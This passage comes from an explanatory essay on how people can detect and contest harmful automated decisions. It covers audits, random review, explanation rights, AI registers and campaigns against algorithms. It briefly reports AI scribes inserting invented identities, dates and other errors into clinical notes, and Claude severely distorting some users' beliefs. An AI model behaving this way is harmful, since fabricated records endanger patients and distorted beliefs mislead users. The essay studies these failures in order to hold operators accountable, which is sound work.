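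*One note in three* (2026) reports an audit of AI scribes that met some of these conditions. The auditors ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded from real practice and some scripted. AI models searched the 565 notes for errors, and two other models then tried to refute the important ones. After the auditors set aside invented identities and dates, which a patient's record would have supplied, 24.8% of the notes still had errors. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study checked 12 of the findings and agreed with all of them.

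The consultations were not a random sample of ordinary practice, so the rate in daily use could be higher or lower. Still, the audit suggests that the doctors' comments, which covered fewer than 1% of consultations, may have missed a lot. It also points to a way to reduce the human work in random review, with AI doing most of the reading and people checking a sample of its findings.

### Where random review fails

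A sample of 400 will usually miss rare harms. Anthropic found severe distortion of a user's beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations with Claude. At that rate, 400 random conversations would contain none about 74% of the time. Finding nothing in 400 cases shows only that the rate is probably below 0.75%, so a million decisions could still harm up to 7,500 people. Pooled reports are better at finding rare problems because the few people affected can come forward.

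Reviewers can therefore use pooled reports to decide where to run random checks. If reports suggest that a lender treats older women badly, reviewers can randomly select 400 of its decisions about older women and 400 about everyone else, and compare the error rates. That would help show whether older women suffer more errors or merely report more of them.

Random review also needs an agreed standard for what counts as wrong. Reviewers who accepted the Dutch all-or-nothing rule would have approved most of the demands that ruined parents. There may be no such standard for a social media feed.

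An operator can game the review by leaving awkward cases out of the pool, tidying the files first or drawing new samples until it gets one it likes. The sample is safer if an outsider draws it after the decisions are final. Even an honest review may change nothing. The department behind Robodebt went ahead despite its own unfavourable analysis of income averaging.

### Why an explanation is not a way to challenge

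Lawmakers often respond to automated decisions by giving people a right to an explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that this doesn't enable anyone to challenge a decision. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her for "insufficient credit history" still can't check the lender's data or find out whether it accepted similar people. Stewart proposes giving people a right to submit altered versions of their own applications and see whether the outcome changes. The lender would not have to reveal how its model works.

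Stewart coded 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 19 countries. Among the resolved cases, people with at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people with none won one of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court. The coding may also widen the gap, because in borderline cases Stewart counted plaintiffs as having evidence if they could make specific, testable claims. A strong case could therefore itself count as access to evidence. Even with full access to evidence, all six cases against online platforms failed because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from many claims over what their users post.

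Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion through a formal argument. Suppose an explanation shows that an applicant's chances would have improved if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems absurd, and it suggests that the model makes mistakes about people like her. But the model may still be right about her. They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify overturning her own decision:

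- the lender had false information about her, and the true information would change the result
- the lender ignored a fact that should have settled the matter, much as Meta might overlook Ana's photograph of her prize winner
- another model with equally good support reaches the opposite result about her

This argument exposes a weakness in Stewart's proposal. An applicant who changes the loan amount and gets a strange answer has found only an error in a case similar to her own. She has much stronger grounds to challenge the refusal if correcting a false entry turns it into an approval. Such testing would also cost lenders money and might help dishonest applicants learn which answers to give. Stewart would limit that risk in sensitive areas by letting only licensed representatives run the tests.

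Both proposals strengthen the third step of the feedback channel, where someone checks whether a decision was right. They do less for the fourth, since each applicant tests only her own case. Freiesleben and colleagues also judge decisions by the decision-maker's own principles, so their evidence would not help someone who objects to the rule itself as too harsh.

### Registers that inform without letting people object

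Some governments publish registers of the AI systems they use. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Canada's federal register, which found that the register offers visibility without contestability. The paper uses "visibility" to mean that the state knows which systems it runs and who is responsible for them, and "contestability" to mean that an affected person can learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and get it corrected.

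Gaikwad and colleagues found a similar gap in North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and analysed its policies alongside those of other states. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right, so a person who isn't notified can't use it to demand a notice.

The US federal government has required agencies to list their AI systems since 2020. In 2024 it also required them to notify the people affected and offer a way to opt out, human review and appeal. In April 2025 it dropped the notice and opt-out requirements but kept appeals. A person may therefore have a right to appeal a decision without knowing that AI influenced it.

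A register costs little compared with reviewing decisions, and an agency can comply by filing a vague entry. But a register can still help people learn that a system exists. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Pittsburgh experimented with crime-prediction software for more than a year before the public learned of it.

### What makes operators respond

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended with an organisation abandoning the system. They built a timeline of each campaign from news reports, court papers and other public records, then looked for recurring events and for differences between quick and slow cases. These cases can't show how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented ones from a range of fields.

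Most of the organisations that stopped using an algorithm did so by choice, often after press coverage. Oregon's human services department dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that officials used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone chatbots were easier to abandon than algorithms that other processes depended on. Withdrawal took far longer when critics had to go to court. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho, whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut, spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

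Critics in Missouri gathered evidence about a proposed algorithm before it had made any decisions. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled out assessments for 1,200 patients, to estimate how the system would affect those patients. They could do this only because the state had announced its plans in advance.

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, paid closer attention to how operators resist. One researcher coded all 43 of their cases, and two others checked half each. They disagreed on 12, mostly because the first coder had missed some sources, and settled these together. The team drew partly on Johnson and colleagues' collection, so the two studies are not fully independent. They found six common responses:

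| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot "a separate legal entity" |
| Deny or play down the harm | An official of a US eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing a complaint about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can challenge | Arkansas argued that patients must finish its internal appeals before going to court |
| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then UK prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
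| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its home-care formula was a trade secret |
| Concede a little or delay | Amazon continued a disputed practice while it appealed against a fine |

Operators backed down most quickly when the harm was plain, responsibility was clear and an easy alternative was available. The UK, for example, replaced its exam algorithm with teachers' grades within the year. Publicity helped, but not enough when there was no alternative or the regulator lacked power. European authorities have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI several times, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

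Both studies rely on public sources, so they may overstate the power of publicity. An operator that quietly fixed its system after an internal review would probably not appear in either. But the findings suggest that good evidence from pooled reports and random checks makes harm harder to deny and can show who is responsible for it, though it doesn't give operators a cheaper alternative or regulators new powers.

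The Idaho case shows how long the last step can take. When the state refused to reveal its formula, the plaintiffs switched from challenging the calculation to arguing that people had no fair chance to dispute the cuts. They won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace the formula, but Pi and colleagues report that the replacement had not been fully introduced by 2026.

Abandoning an algorithm doesn't undo its decisions, and most of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied never revisited them. As far as the researchers know, employers did not reread the job applications their software had rejected. The Oregon department did not reopen its closed child welfare cases.
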